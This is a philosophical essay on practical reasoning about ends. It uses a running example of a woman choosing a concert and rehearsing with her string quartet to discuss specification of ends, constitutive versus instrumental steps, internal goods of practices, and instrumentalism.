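Many different machines would fit the description of Aramis, and all three of Maya's concerts fit the description of her general end. If that end determined which concert she should choose, she could deduce the answer. Otherwise, she needs some other reason to choose the trio, and a sceptic will suspect that she just felt like going to it. Richardson himself raised this problem in his doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), asking how one avoids specifying ends arbitrarily.

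Furlan thinks nobody has fully answered this. There are many ways to specify a principle, and he knows of no worked-out method for comparing them. He also reports an objection from the bioethicist Robert Veatch, who suspects that people who specify their principles have already ranked them without saying so. Maya, for example, gave up the large hall and treated her bedtime as almost fixed, but she could have kept it and decided that an early night could wait until Saturday. Veatch would ask why she had to change her plans for the concert instead of her bedtime. Removing the conflict doesn't explain her choice, because the other change would have removed it too.

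One can also reason from earlier cases. Carson Strong, a critic of specification, compares cases to decide which principle has priority. But Rauprich (2011), in *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts*, argues that Strong's approach is very similar to specification in structure and function. Maya compared Friday with her last visit to the large hall, which helped only because she could say what had been wrong with that earlier evening.

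Richardson argues that a person should specify each end so that *all* her ends fit together as well as possible. In his dissertation, he bases this on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom and gives a role to trained perception, which helps a person notice which of her ends are at stake. Maya's memory of the queue for drinks similarly helped her notice that she wanted to talk to her father. That gave her a reason to choose the small hall, which wanting to hear a concert did not give her by itself.

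In *Practical coherence*, Richardson (1994) explains why this can count as support. He denies that our norms form a pyramid, in which one or a few self-evident principles at the top justify everything below. If there are any firm starting points, they are likely to be specific and scattered. Other norms in the system can therefore support a step from one norm to a conclusion that does not follow from it. In a review of the book, Eugene Garver quotes Richardson's claim that some of our firmest judgments are quite concrete. Richardson was replying to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted a few very general axioms. Maya, for example, may be more certain that she should not turn up exhausted for Saturday's shift than she is of any theory about work or leisure.

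This gives Richardson a partial answer to Veatch. Maya could hold her bedtime fairly fixed because other things depended on it, including the colleagues who would have to cover for her. Her other ends gave less support to the large hall. She did not need to rank sleep above music in general, or convert both into units of something else. In *Reflective sovereignty*, Richardson (1994) explicitly says that coherence should guide such choices without a common measure. This makes it hard to say how much better one specification fits than another, and two could easily fit her ends about equally well. In that case she can pick either, and having to do so doesn't seem to be a serious problem for Richardson's view.

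Coherence is a less reliable guide when circumstances keep changing. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), argues that coherence as philosophers normally conceive of it cannot be enough for rationality, because even a small change may radically alter which set of goals is most coherent. A person who always switched to the most coherent set would keep abandoning her plans. The dissertation recommends flexibility early in planning and more inertia later. On Tuesday, Maya should be willing to rethink the evening if she hears about a better concert. By Friday afternoon, when her father is on the train, a slightly more coherent plan is no longer worth the trouble of switching.

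### A self-serving specification

Suppose Maya has been hoping all week to see a friend's band, which is playing in a cellar on Friday. The show is standing room only and finishes at nine. She has told her father, who has a bad hip and dislikes loud music, that she will take him to a concert. She reasons that the band's performance is a concert, so she decides to take him to it.

This plan meets Richardson's conditions. If she takes her father to hear the band, she has taken him to a concert, and the added clauses specify where they will go and what they will hear. The plan also fits several of her other ends, since she will support her friend, spend very little and be in bed by ten. If the best specification were the one that served the most ends, the cellar might well be a better choice than the trio.

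Richardson can reply that Maya has left out some of her ends. She wants her father to enjoy himself, and she wants to talk to him, which she can't do next to a loudspeaker. She may also firmly believe that it would be shabby to make him stand for two hours. Once she takes this into account, the cellar fits her ends badly. I think this reply is good as far as it goes, because people who specify in their own favour often do it by not thinking about the ends that would get in the way.

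But Maya could also make everything fit by changing more of her ends, since Richardson allows that any commitment is open to revision. She could decide that she wants her father to see more of her life, and that a little discomfort is part of that. If she is selfish enough, she may have nothing to revise, because she may never have cared whether he enjoyed the evening. An appeal to coherence can then show that she has failed to respect her own ends only if she had better ones to begin with. Garver notes that Richardson himself admits that interest, perversity, vice and stupidity will remain the most stubborn obstacles to deliberating well about ends.

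The risk is greater with prohibitions. Adding a clause to an end makes the end harder to achieve, but adding one to a prohibition may leave Maya with fewer things to avoid. In an example Furlan reports, Richardson starts with the norm that one should not directly kill innocent persons. He suggests that reflection could lead to a norm that protects human beings who have attained self-consciousness, and those with the genetic potential for it who would not be better off dead. This second norm would not generally forbid killing human beings who meet neither description. Someone could therefore obey it and still break the first, unless the human beings it leaves out were never "persons" in the relevant sense. The specification depends on that disputed claim about who counts as a person, and people with an interest in the outcome could easily persuade themselves of it.

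Furlan objects more generally that a specification cannot both satisfy the original norm and change its content. This seems too strong for ends. Maya's end of hearing the trio is different from her end of hearing some concert, yet she cannot achieve the first without achieving the second. His objection is more worrying for prohibitions, where the change may permit what the original norm ruled out.

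On Wiggins's reading of Aristotle, a self-indulgent person's choices reveal his misconceptions of the end, and we wish for the good because we think it good, rather than thinking it good because we wish for it. Maya could then be wrong about what a good evening with her father is, however well her answer fits with everything else she wants. This explains the mistake of choosing the cellar better than an appeal to coherence alone, but it requires that there be something for her to be wrong about, which Richardson's sceptical opponent will deny. Without settling that, she could still ask herself whether she would have chosen the cellar if the band had been strangers, and whether she would be comfortable telling her father why she chose it.

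## When is an action part of its end and not a means to it?

English translations of Aristotle say that we deliberate about "means", but the Greek phrase is closer to "what is toward the end". Wiggins takes the phrase to cover both what helps to produce an end that is already settled and what in itself counts as partly or completely realizing the end. Maya's bus ride helps her to hear the concert, while listening to the slow movement is part of hearing it.

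Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, doubts that Aristotle thought we deliberate about what our ends consist in. She points out that the Greek verb for deliberating does not appear in the passages Wiggins cites for his second notion. When Aristotle inquires into happiness, he uses words such as "consider", "search for" and "define". On her reading, people can reason about what an end consists in, but Aristotle reserves the word "deliberation" for choices among things in their power. If she is right, Aristotle allowed less deliberation than Wiggins thinks. Wiggins's distinction still holds, though, because listening to the slow movement is within Maya's power and is not a cause of her hearing the concert.

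### Putting as part of golf

Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, illustrates the second notion with golf. A golfer has to buy a club before he can play, and he buys it in order to play, but when he putts he is already playing. Putting is one part of golf, not a preliminary to it. Ackrill adds that playing golf can itself be part of having a good holiday. If someone asks the golfer why he is putting, he can say that he is playing golf, and if they ask why he is doing that, he can say that he is enjoying his holiday. Both times he explains what he is doing by a wider end rather than by something that comes afterwards.

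Ackrill needs the example because Aristotle says that we choose some things both for their own sake and for the sake of *eudaimonia*. Ackrill takes *eudaimonia* to mean something like the best possible life, rather than a reward for living it. Aristotle's claim would be puzzling if doing one thing for the sake of another always meant using the first to produce the second. But if acting courageously is part of the best life, a person can value it for itself and also choose it for the sake of that life.

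Ackrill claims that an ingredient of an end *can* be an end in itself, but the golf example does not show that every ingredient is one. A golfer who dreads short putts may putt only because a round of golf includes putting. Ackrill also claims that the main ingredients of eudaimonia are ends in themselves, and that claim needs its own defence.

### Playing a movement, casting a vote, working a pump

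On Sundays Maya's quartet plays a piece in four movements, and playing the second movement is part of playing the piece. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality gives the similar example of playing one measure of a sonata, but counts this as a kind of means. For the movement to be part of her playing the piece, Maya has to know which piece they are playing and roughly where they are in it. If she played the same notes alone on Wednesday to practise her fingering, she would not be playing the piece. The step can go wrong if she leaves something out, perhaps by turning two pages at once and skipping the minuet, or if the cellist has to go home before the finale.

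An action can fail and still be part of its end. A missed putt is as much a part of a golfer's round as a successful one, and Pike (2018), in *Action Theory and the Value of Sport*, argues that failed and incomplete actions are constitutive of sport. Ordering a club, by contrast, is a means to playing, so if the club never arrives, the order contributes nothing to the golfer's game.

Some actions realize an end by convention. Maya's father belongs to a gardening club whose members vote by raising a hand. When the chair asks for those in favour and he raises his, he has voted. Nothing else has to happen first, whereas Maya still has to attend the concert after she gets off the bus. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, borrows a similar example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which saying something can be making a promise, which can then and there be restoring a friendship.

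To vote intentionally, Maya's father has to know that a raised hand counts as a vote and what the vote is about. If he is reaching up to open a window, the chair may count his hand, but he hasn't voted intentionally. He can also raise his hand knowingly and still fail to vote, if his membership has lapsed or the chair has closed the vote. Trying harder to raise his hand would not help, because it is already in the air and the club's rules do not count it.

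Anscombe's best-known example concerns one action under several descriptions. A man is moving his arm up and down. In doing so he is working a pump, and by working it he is refilling the water supply of a house. Someone has poisoned the water, so he is also poisoning the people inside. They are the members of a government, so he is also bringing down the government. Millgram compares these descriptions to Russian dolls, since each fits inside a wider one. If asked why he is moving his arm, the man can reply with the next description, that he is working the pump, and he can answer further questions in the same way.

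An agent acts intentionally only under descriptions that he knows apply to what he is doing. Millgram imagines chopping vegetables for a salad on a board that still has soap on it. He is intentionally making a salad but not intentionally putting soap in it, because he does not know that the soap is there. The agent also has to see each action as a believable way of doing the next. Nobody goes upstairs to fetch a camera that he knows is in the basement. The man at the pump hopes that a new government will create a utopia, but he has no real idea how. Anscombe therefore says that his action includes changing the government but not creating the utopia.

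The man at the pump can fail because a description of his action does not apply. If the household is away, he may pump all morning without poisoning anyone. He can also make a mistake in carrying out his intention. Frey (2017), in *Action, Knowledge, and Human Goodness*, cites Anscombe's comparison of a man shopping from a list with a detective who follows him and records what he buys. If the shopper buys the wrong thing, the mistake is in what he did and changing the list would not correct it, whereas if the detective writes down the wrong thing, the mistake is in his record. An agent also cannot choose the description of his action afterwards. Millgram thinks it would be unworkable if the man could answer a charge of murder by announcing that he had decided his intention was only to earn his pay.

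The pump case differs from the raised hand because some descriptions of the pumping depend on later effects. The man's pumping counts as poisoning the household only if they go on to drink the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers use "end" both for an action, such as illuminating a room, and for a state of affairs, such as the room's being illuminated. Pumping is an instrumental step if the man's end is that the members of the government be dead, but if his end is to poison them, pumping is what the poisoning consists in. To decide whether he has taken an instrumental step, it is better to ask whether his end includes a later effect than to count his actions. If it does, his step towards that effect should be treated as instrumental.

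A later example of Anscombe's, which Millgram quotes, combines several of these relations. Someone puts ink on paper in the form of letters and thereby signs a name. By convention, this counts as joining a petition. Joining the petition is taking part in a campaign to have people tortured under interrogation. It is also keeping a promise to some conspirators, and it avoids trouble with them. Avoiding trouble is an effect of signing, even though the signer has done nothing except write a name.

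### Would something else do as well?

One test for an instrumental step is whether the step could succeed and the end still fail. This does not distinguish a part from a means, since the answer can be yes for both. It does distinguish a part from a complete realization, for which the answer is no. Once Maya's father has validly raised his hand, for example, he has voted. If he voted in order to keep the membership fee down, his vote was an instrumental step towards that further end, which could still fail if he was outvoted.

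It is more useful to ask what else would do as well. Maya would take an equally good taxi instead of the bus. But suppose she could sleep through the slow movement and wake with a perfect memory of it, feeling just as moved as if she had listened. She would have the effects of listening, but she would still have missed the slow movement. Similarly, someone who altered the club's tally might increase the count more reliably than her father does by raising his hand, but altering the tally would not be voting. Maya cannot replace listening to the slow movement with a more efficient cause of hearing the concert, because listening to it is part of hearing the concert, not a cause of it.

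An action that is part of an end can still have substitutes. A golfer who chips the ball in from the rough does not need to putt on that hole, and the gardening club could allow postal votes. These substitutes are acceptable because they count as playing golf or voting within the practice, and having the same result would not be enough.

The two kinds of step can also differ in where their value comes from. If the fire alarm sends everyone home after the first movement, Maya has still had some of what she came for. If she had arrived to find the concert cancelled, a bus ride she took only to get there would have been wasted. So a part's value need not come from a later result, though it may still depend on the whole. Her father, for example, sees value in raising his hand only because it is a way of voting.

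A part can also aim at a result of its own, which creates a puzzle about Aristotle's ethics. He seems to hold that virtuous actions are parts of a good life and that we choose them for their own sake. Yet nobody would go into battle or give away much of her wealth unless it did some good. Hirji (2018), in *Acting virtuously as an end in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, argues that it is not enough to say that these actions are valuable both for their own sake and for their results. If a gift is worth giving because it contributes to the giver's own happiness, giving it looks selfish. But if it is worth giving because it helps someone else, we still need to know why giving it is part of the giver's happiness.

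Hirji distinguishes a virtuous action from "acting virtuously", which means performing such an action as an exercise of one's virtuous character. A gift, for example, is given for the sake of the good it does the recipient, whereas acting virtuously is an end in itself and part of the giver's good life. The giver cannot act virtuously here without giving the gift, so the two are conceptually distinct but do not occur separately. This seems a good answer to the charge that the giver is selfish, because the recipient's need remains the reason for the gift. It also means that giving can be both a means to helping someone and part of living well.

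The remaining test is whether taking the step changes the content of the end. A constitutive step does not change it, and neither does the choice of a bus. Maya's father already wanted to vote when he learned that voting at the club required raising his hand, and learning this did not change what he wanted.

### Finding out what counts and deciding what one wants

Choosing the trio, however, did change Maya's end, because it replaced a general plan to hear a concert with a plan to hear a particular one. A constitutive step identifies what would realize the end as it stands, while a specifying step makes the end more definite. They are easy to confuse because either can begin with the question "What would count as doing that?" When Maya's father asks this about voting, the club secretary can tell him the answer, but when Maya asked it about a good evening, nobody could have answered without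 some idea of what she hoped for.

Richardson's first condition helps to distinguish parts from specifications. Anything that satisfies a specification must also satisfy the more general end. Hearing the trio's whole concert satisfies the end of hearing a concert, but hearing only the first movement does not, so hearing the first movement is a part of that end and not a specification of it. The condition does not settle the voting case, because anyone who votes by raising a hand has voted. In that case, we can ask what Maya's father would do if the chair switched to paper ballots. If he only wanted to vote, he would fill one in. If he had decided to vote where his neighbours could see him, he would have made his end more definite, and a secret paper ballot would frustrate it.

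Cammack quotes Terence Irwin's view that practical thought about "constituent 'means'" is also concerned with ends. This is plausible for happiness, where much of the difficulty is finding out what the constituents are, but less so for voting, where the rules already determine what counts as voting. Cammack also objects that if "what is toward the end" includes the question of what is to count as the end, it is unclear what would be left for "deliberation about the end" to cover. She is objecting to a reading of Aristotle, but her objection also gives us a reason to distinguish constitutive steps from specifying ones. If we treated every choice about what an end involves as finding one of its constituents, we could not say when the end itself had changed.

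### A question in the interval

A single action can still both make an end more specific and be part of it. Maya wants a proper talk with her father during the interval on Friday, and she has ordered drinks in advance so that they won't have to queue. She hasn't decided what to talk about, which could be family news or their views of the pianist. When the interval begins, she asks him why he gave up playing the piano. By asking, she settles on a talk about his life before she was born, which makes her end more definite. Her question is also the first part of that talk, whereas ordering the drinks was only preparation for it.

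She could have specified her end and started to realize it in separate steps. If she had chosen the subject on the way to the hall, her question would have started the talk without specifying her end any further. If she had then lost her nerve before asking it, she would have specified her end without doing anything to realize it.

The steps can also go wrong separately. If the foyer is so noisy that her father doesn't hear her, the talk has not begun, but she may still have chosen a good subject, and she can ask again more loudly. If he hears her and answers politely but would plainly rather discuss the music, the talk has begun, but she may have chosen the wrong subject, and asking more loudly will not help.

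## How do people reason within activities they value for their own sake?

Maya's talk with her father would be worth having even if nothing came of it. Aristotle called such activities "doing" and contrasted them with "making", which aims at a product. O'Connell (2018), in *The Efficacy of the Good*, says that making, as in a craft, has its end outside itself, while doing has its end within itself. A builder wants a house to be standing when he has finished. Maya's quartet has made no product when it packs up on a Sunday evening, but she doesn't think the evening was wasted.

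A builder can ask whether each step will help produce the house. Maya's playing doesn't produce anything later that she could judge her choices by, yet she and her friends argue about how to play and sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

### Activities that can be finished and activities that can't

Aristotle draws a related distinction in the *Metaphysics*. Someone who is learning a thing has not yet learned it, but someone who is seeing has already seen. In *The Midlife Crisis*, Kieran Setiya (2014) thinks this may be the contrast between *telic* and *atelic* activities. A telic activity, such as walking home, aims at a final state in which it is complete. Going for a walk is atelic because a person can stop walking but never completes it.

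When Maya plays a piece with her quartet on Sundays, she is engaged in a telic activity and an atelic one at the same time. Playing the piece is telic because it is complete when the quartet reaches the last chord. Playing quartets with these three friends is atelic because no number of pieces would complete it.

Setiya thinks that a life devoted to telic activities is in a way self-defeating. A scientist who cares about solving a problem engages with it by trying to solve it, and once she succeeds, she has nothing left to do with it. He compares this to making friends for the sake of saying goodbye. His remedy is to care more about atelic activities and to reverse the usual order of reasons. A person can build a matchstick model of a stadium in order to spend time with her friends, rather than meet them in order to build it. Similarly, Maya tries to reach the end of the finale in order to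 be playing.

A person need not value an atelic activity for its own sake, since she might stroll about only to get her energy back. Setiya also allows that people can value a telic activity for more than its effects. He is tempted to say, "with some anxiety and much self-doubt", that in an ideal life we could treat telic activities purely as means. The quartet example gives some support to his doubt. If the four always stopped before the finale, Maya would still mind, even though she would have spent just as long playing with her friends.

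### Goods that only players can have

In *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a child who plays chess to win candy. As long as the child wants only candy, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Later he may come to care about playing well. MacIntyre comments that a child who cheats then "will be defeating not me, but himself or herself" (quoted in the blog post *After Virtue / Alasdair MacIntyre*, 2019).

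MacIntyre calls the candy an external good of chess, because there are always other ways to get candy. Adults play for external goods too, such as money and prestige. A person can get an internal good only by taking part in the activity, or one very like it, according to its standards. *Missing the point?* (2026), another blog post, gives a certain tactical awareness and a particular strategic imagination as examples. MacIntyre calls an established, cooperative activity with internal goods a *practice*. Quartet playing seems to be one. Maya did not invent its standards, and when she began she could not have said what was good about a well-judged entry.

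MacIntyre's distinction does not match Aristotle's. He counts excellent portraits, which are products, among the internal goods of portrait painting, along with the good of living a painter's life. A portrait's excellence is internal because nobody could achieve it, or properly recognize it, without some grasp of painting. The painter's fee is an external good. Internal and external goods are harder to separate in a trade than in a hobby, and Sinnicks discusses Hager's challenge that productive activities depend more closely on external goods than other practices do. A painter who ignored what sitters would pay for might soon have to stop painting. Nobody pays Maya's quartet, so it is an easier case for MacIntyre.

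### Trying to win for the sake of the game

C. Thi Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, starts from Bernard Suits's view that playing a game means voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Marathon runners do not take taxis to the finish line. Someone who only wanted to get a ball through a hoop could come back after hours with a ladder. Basketball players adopt that goal, and the rules that make it harder to reach, because together they make the activity possible.

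Maya takes the bus because she wants to be at the concert, so she chooses the means for the sake of the end. In what Nguyen calls striving play, a player reverses this order and takes on the goal of winning because he wants the struggle. An achievement player wants the win itself or something that follows from it, such as prize money. A striving player may still have an ulterior purpose. Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife partly for their health, and during a game he tries hard to beat her. But if a professional offered free lessons to him alone, he thinks he could reasonably refuse them, because the games would become one-sided. Refusing would make no sense if he wanted to win as often as possible.

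Nguyen argues that a striving player, who plays for the sake of the struggle, would spoil the game by keeping that purpose in mind as he plays. In chess without a clock, it would give him a reason to put off checkmate. Nguyen tells of a ten-year-old who was beating his father at Monopoly and enjoyed it so much that he kept giving his father money so that he could bankrupt him again. To be absorbed in a game, a player has to treat winning as something very like a final end while the game lasts. He still keeps some distance from it, since he will stop if the fire alarm goes off or nobody is having fun. Nguyen calls winning a *disposable end*, which the player no longer cares about once the game is over.

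Camp points out that disposable ends are not especially unusual, since people often take up knitting or kickboxing for health or company. Nguyen's more surprising cases are ones where the temporary end conflicts with the lasting one. In Twister, for example, the players try to keep their balance, though the best part is when everyone falls over. None of them had a standing wish to stay upright on a mat, so they are not just focusing for a while on an end they already had, as a sceptic might say.

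A person can achieve only some aims by absorbing herself in an activity. She can relax by becoming absorbed in a game, because the only obstacle to relaxing was thinking about it. But she could not come to love someone this way if her reason for loving him was still her own pleasure. According to Nguyen, absorption stops the player from thinking about her reasons but doesn't change them, and a selfish reason is incompatible with love whether or not the person is thinking of it.

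Maya's playing only partly fits Nguyen's model. On Sunday she may care intensely about getting through a page without stopping, and by Monday she has forgotten it. But she would gladly take free lessons from a violist, because she does want to play well. She isn't pretending to need this for the evening, or adopting it as a goal just to have something to struggle with.

### Coming to value something for its own sake

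Maya has not always cared about quartets. Suppose that when she moved to the town, she wanted something to do on her empty Sundays, and a colleague mentioned three people who needed a violist. If she joined them in order to have something to care about, it may seem that she must still be playing for that reason, and so as a means to that end.

David Schmidtz (2008) argues in *Choosing Ends* that a person can choose an activity as a means to an earlier end and still pursue it for its own sake. His example is Kate, a teenager who has no idea what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her earlier end *maieutic*, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another end. She chose surgery because she wanted a career to pursue, but her reason for pursuing it may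 be different.

Schmidtz rejects the obvious objection that a person must go on pursuing an end for whatever reason made her choose it. He replies that this is a claim about psychology, and probably a false one. He may have encouraged his own love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but it is hardly plausible that he must therefore lose interest in writing when he retires. An earlier end can also disappear without taking away the reasons for the later one. Kate's teenage wish to settle on a career disappears because she has settled on one, and she still has her reasons for being a surgeon. If she had instead become a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason left to operate once she stopped wanting prestige.

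Kate's choice of surgery also differs from specifying an end. Someone who wants aerobic exercise and decides to run two miles still has to run before he gets any exercise. But Kate wanted to settle on a career, and she achieves that end as soon as she settles on surgery, before she has operated on anyone.

Schmidtz does not think people acquire final ends just by deciding to. He says we want someone to love, but we come to love a particular person gradually, by spending time with them and trying to make them happy. Maya may have gone rather dutifully on the first few Sundays, but she kept going, learned to hear the inner parts, and at some point began to look forward to it.

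Schmidtz goes on to ask whether every final end could be justified in this way. The most general maieutic end he describes is finding something to live for. Having things to live for strengthens a person's will to survive, and surviving lets her pursue them, so each end in the loop has a justification. This circle is less suspicious than it looks, because each link is a claim about what helps people that could turn out to be false. The argument is better at explaining why Kate should have *some* final ends than why she should choose surgery over law, if either would give her something to live for. To compare the two, she can draw on ends she did not choose, such as wanting to be good at what she does. Schmidtz thinks such ends give people a fairly stable starting point, even if they later outgrow it.

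### Eight bars of a finale

This Sunday the quartet keeps getting out of sync at the same place in the finale. For eight bars the first violin passes a tune to Maya's viola while the cello plays fast notes underneath, and by the end the cello is half a beat behind. The cellist has to leave in forty minutes. The first violinist proposes taking the whole movement more slowly. The second violinist proposes that the cellist leave out every other note, arguing that the harmony would stay the same and nobody is listening anyway. Maya wants to spend twenty minutes playing the eight bars slowly with just the cellist.

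Some of what the players have to consider is about results. Spending twenty minutes on this passage will leave no time for the minuet. Slow practice might not cure the problem, and a metronome might cure it faster. These are questions about means, and the players can answer them as they would questions about a bus. If the cellist could fix the passage just as well by practising at home, the group could save the time.

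Other considerations are about playing well. The players try the slower speed first, and it keeps them together, but the tune now plods. They hadn't realized until they heard it how much the movement depended on sounding light. Their aim of playing the finale well has become more specific, as Maya's idea of a good evening did when she remembered the queue for drinks. They now want to play it together *and* lightly, so they reject the first violinist's proposal, although it did what he said it would.

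The second violinist's proposal to leave out some of the cellist's notes would keep the quartet together at full speed. But the cellist came to play those notes, and omitting them would remove the difficulty by giving up part of what the quartet was trying to do, a little like taking a taxi in a marathon. Simplifying a part isn't always cheating, however. If the cellist had hurt her hand, playing half the notes might be the best she could do. The standards of quartet playing don't settle such cases on their own, so the players have to judge what can be left out of the piece.

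So they do as Maya suggests. After ten minutes she notices that she has been taking her entry from the first violin, and that if she listens to the cello instead, the two of them stay together. Listening to the cello is a means of coming in on time, and it is also part of playing in a quartet, which consists largely of listening and adjusting to other people. If she had taken her cue from a light on her music stand, she would have been just as punctual, but she would have been playing less well with the others.

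### Why a recording would not do

Maya has no use for a recording on Sundays, however good it is. If a loudspeaker could produce exactly the sound the four of them would make on their best day, they might enjoy listening, but they would then want to play.

Nguyen helps explain this by pointing out that only the person acting can have certain experiences, such as deciding something or working it out. Anyone can admire a chess move that both escapes a trap and threatens the opponent, but only the player can feel her abilities fit what the position required. Maya has an experience of this kind when the eight bars finally hold together. A listener could hear that her entry was well timed but wouldn't have the experience of timing it.

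But she might miss more than the experience, just as a perfect memory of the slow movement would not have made up for sleeping through it. MacIntyre's account fits this better because it ties the good to taking part.

Even if playing music is valuable only because music is worth hearing, a recording might not do as well. Setiya shows why, using composing as his example. Composing gets its value from something else, since there would be no reason to compose music if nobody had reason to listen to it or perform it. But composing is not related to listening only as a means, so it can add something to a life that already contains plenty of listening. The same could be true of playing. Sylvan's account of acting for the sake of values concerns the same kind of relation, which also held between the scarf and the friendship it stood for.

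The quartet might still use a recording to find out in which bar the cello starts to fall behind.

### Are these steps means after all?

Maya does nearly everything in the rehearsal for a further purpose. She tunes so that her strings will match the others, and she plays slowly so that she will later be able to play fast. Setiya concedes that people engage in atelic activities, which have no built-in endpoint, by doing things they can finish. To do philosophy, for example, someone has to read a book or work through a problem. Similarly, to play quartets, Maya has to play this one and get from each bar to the next.

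Candace Vogler makes this into a general claim about action. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports her view, whenever (or almost whenever) a person has a reason to do something, she has a *calculative* reason, namely that doing it is a step towards the point where her action ends or a part of some larger whole. She may have other reasons as well, but they organize and adjust actions that already have this structure. On this view, Maya's concern for lightness affects how the quartet proceeds from bar to bar, but their playing must already have this calculative structure.

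Vogler may well be right about the structure. But her calculative reasons include reasons for doing the parts of an action as well as reasons for taking means in the narrow sense. So it does not follow from her view that the quartet reasons only in the way Maya does when she decides to take a bus.

In activities like playing in a quartet, standards internal to the activity limit the means people use. Ordinary means have limits too, but people can ignore those limits and still fully achieve their end. Maya would not steal a car to get to a concert, but if she did, she would still get there, and her wrong would be of another kind. If the cellist drops half her notes to keep up, the quartet reaches the last chord together but has done less of what it set out to do. The same is true of a child who cheats at chess once he cares about the game.

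The standards also affect when it makes sense to stop. Vogler observes that someone who keeps chopping nuts after the salad is finished has made a mistake. But the quartet makes no mistake when it finishes the finale with five minutes to spare and plays it again. Vogler could say that the second playing is a new action with its own end, which seems fair. The players still need a reason to begin it, though, and finishing the piece cannot be the whole reason, since they have just finished it.

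The reply is weaker for steps to which the standards don't apply. Maya marks her new entry with a pencil, though a pen would have done, and she carries a spare string in case one breaks. These steps are instrumental in the plainest sense, and they make up much of any rehearsal. Someone who thinks all practical reasoning is about means could also count the standards as part of the end. But, as with Maya's good evening, none of the players could have stated that end at the start.

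Whether a solution is good also depends on why the quartet is playing. If a couple hired them to play during a wedding dinner, the cellist could leave out every other note with a clear conscience, provided the guests still enjoyed themselves. She might regret how she played, but she would still have given the couple the background music they asked for.

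## Can every such step be redescribed as choosing a means?

An opponent could accept everything Maya does from Monday to Sunday and still deny that it involves more than one kind of reasoning. The opponent would say that she takes the bus, picks the trio and practises eight bars because she expects each to get her something she wants. Instrumentalism is the view that all practical reasoning has this form. Candace Vogler regards it as the default view among philosophers today, despite decades of refutations. Elijah Millgram attacks it in his doctoral dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), and suggests that it dominates mainly because nobody has clearly set out the alternatives.

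### Can reason criticise an end?

In *Instrumentalism*, Fehige (2001) defends a moderate version of instrumentalism, on which a person's choice of means can be more or less rational but her ends cannot. On this view, she has reason to have one end rather than another only when this affects how far she attains her ends in general.

Fehige imagines a man who wants to get rid of a toothache. He knows that aspirin would help, that nothing else would, and that taking it would not interfere with anything else he cares about, yet he doesn't find it advisable to take one. Fehige says we would suspect that the man had worse problems than the toothache. But if an aspirin would serve none of a man's past, present or future desires, it is hard to see what reason he could have to take it. Reason is also neutral between collecting stamps and collecting coins. It is even neutral about counting blades of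 grass, provided the person really wants to do it and nothing else she wants is at stake.

The answer depends largely on what a desire is. For Fehige, to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to feel pleased when one pictures it fully and clearly, or at least more pleased than when one pictures the opposite. The thing desired need not itself be a pleasure, since someone can be pleased by the thought of flowers growing on his grave. Fehige rejects the idea that a desire is just a tendency to act, because a tendency to buy a Rembrandt would not make it wise to buy one.

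This gives Fehige a good account of how Maya chose the trio. When she remembered the queue for drinks, she pictured the two evenings more fully and found that the quiet one pleased her more. Reason helped her notice an end she already had rather than giving her a new one. This explains why it helped to have both programmes in front of her, which calling the trio a "means" does not. But it assumes that there was already a fact about how she would feel, and picturing the evening may have shaped her feelings as well as revealed them. Even if Fehige is right, finding out what one wants is different from finding a means to it. The man with the toothache already knows what he wants. Fehige's thesis is about what reason can criticise, so someone who accepts it can still allow that people take more than one kind of step.

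Millgram's dissertation describes three ways of reasoning about ends themselves. People can learn what their desires are really for, discover that those desires are incompatible, and so have to revise them. They can attend to pleasure to learn what is worth wanting for its own sake. And love or friendship can lead them to adjust their ends rationally.

Fehige can accommodate the first two. He agrees that people should revise their desires, and he thinks they should cultivate ones they can satisfy together. Pleasure is already part of his definition of desire. He challenges his opponents to produce a case where reason recommends a change of desire that does not promise more fulfilment overall. Elsewhere, Millgram offers genuine novelty as such a case, since new and surprising things can make our old interests obsolete. Fehige replies that we can ask how the person would have felt if she had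 vividly imagined the new thing. This test is difficult to apply to Maya's first months in the quartet, because to imagine a well-judged entry vividly she would have needed an ear that she acquired only by playing. Fehige adds that if the change was good for her, he would recommend it too, because he thinks a person's good is the fulfilment of her desires.

Love is a harder case for Fehige. Suppose Maya's father takes up roses and she comes to care how they do because he cares. If the roses usually die, her caring brings her more disappointment than satisfaction, but it doesn't seem unreasonable. Fehige could answer that she also wants to share her father's interests, and that satisfying this desire makes up for the disappointment. Perhaps it does, but it would be strange if her caring became a mistake whenever her total disappointment was greater than her total satisfaction.

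Fehige's standard also doesn't clearly distinguish specifying an end from replacing it. He approves of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus's advice to want events to happen as they do happen. He says constantly changing one's desires would rarely be worthwhile, since new projects require new skills and friends, but he thinks it is right to change a desire when doing so has few drawbacks. Suppose the trio sells out and Maya could easily talk herself into wanting an evening alone. By Fehige's standard, this might be just as good as finding another quiet concert, though Maya would say that only the concert would still be an evening with her father. For simplicity, Fehige counts past desires too, which would give her old wish some weight, but he warns that the truth may be more complicated.

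### Stretching the word "means"

An instrumentalist could also reduce all these steps to one kind by using "means" in the broad sense, which already includes the parts of an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality also counts as means registering for a conference, which fulfils a precondition for attending it, and vaccinating a child against a disease that might stop them from finishing the school year. The instrumentalist could add specific versions of an end, so that hearing the trio counts as a means of hearing a concert.

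This has two advantages. It explains in one way why people say "in order to" in all these cases. It also fits the requirement of means-end coherence, which depends only on what a person believes she must intend. Suppose Maya intends to play the finale and believes that she will play it only if she now intends to play the eight bars. If she doesn't intend to play them, she is incoherent in the same way as if she had ignored the last bus. Sylvan complains that philosophers often state the requirement in terms of what is necessary for an end, without saying that it is a necessary *means*. This looseness does no harm when checking whether someone's intentions fit together.

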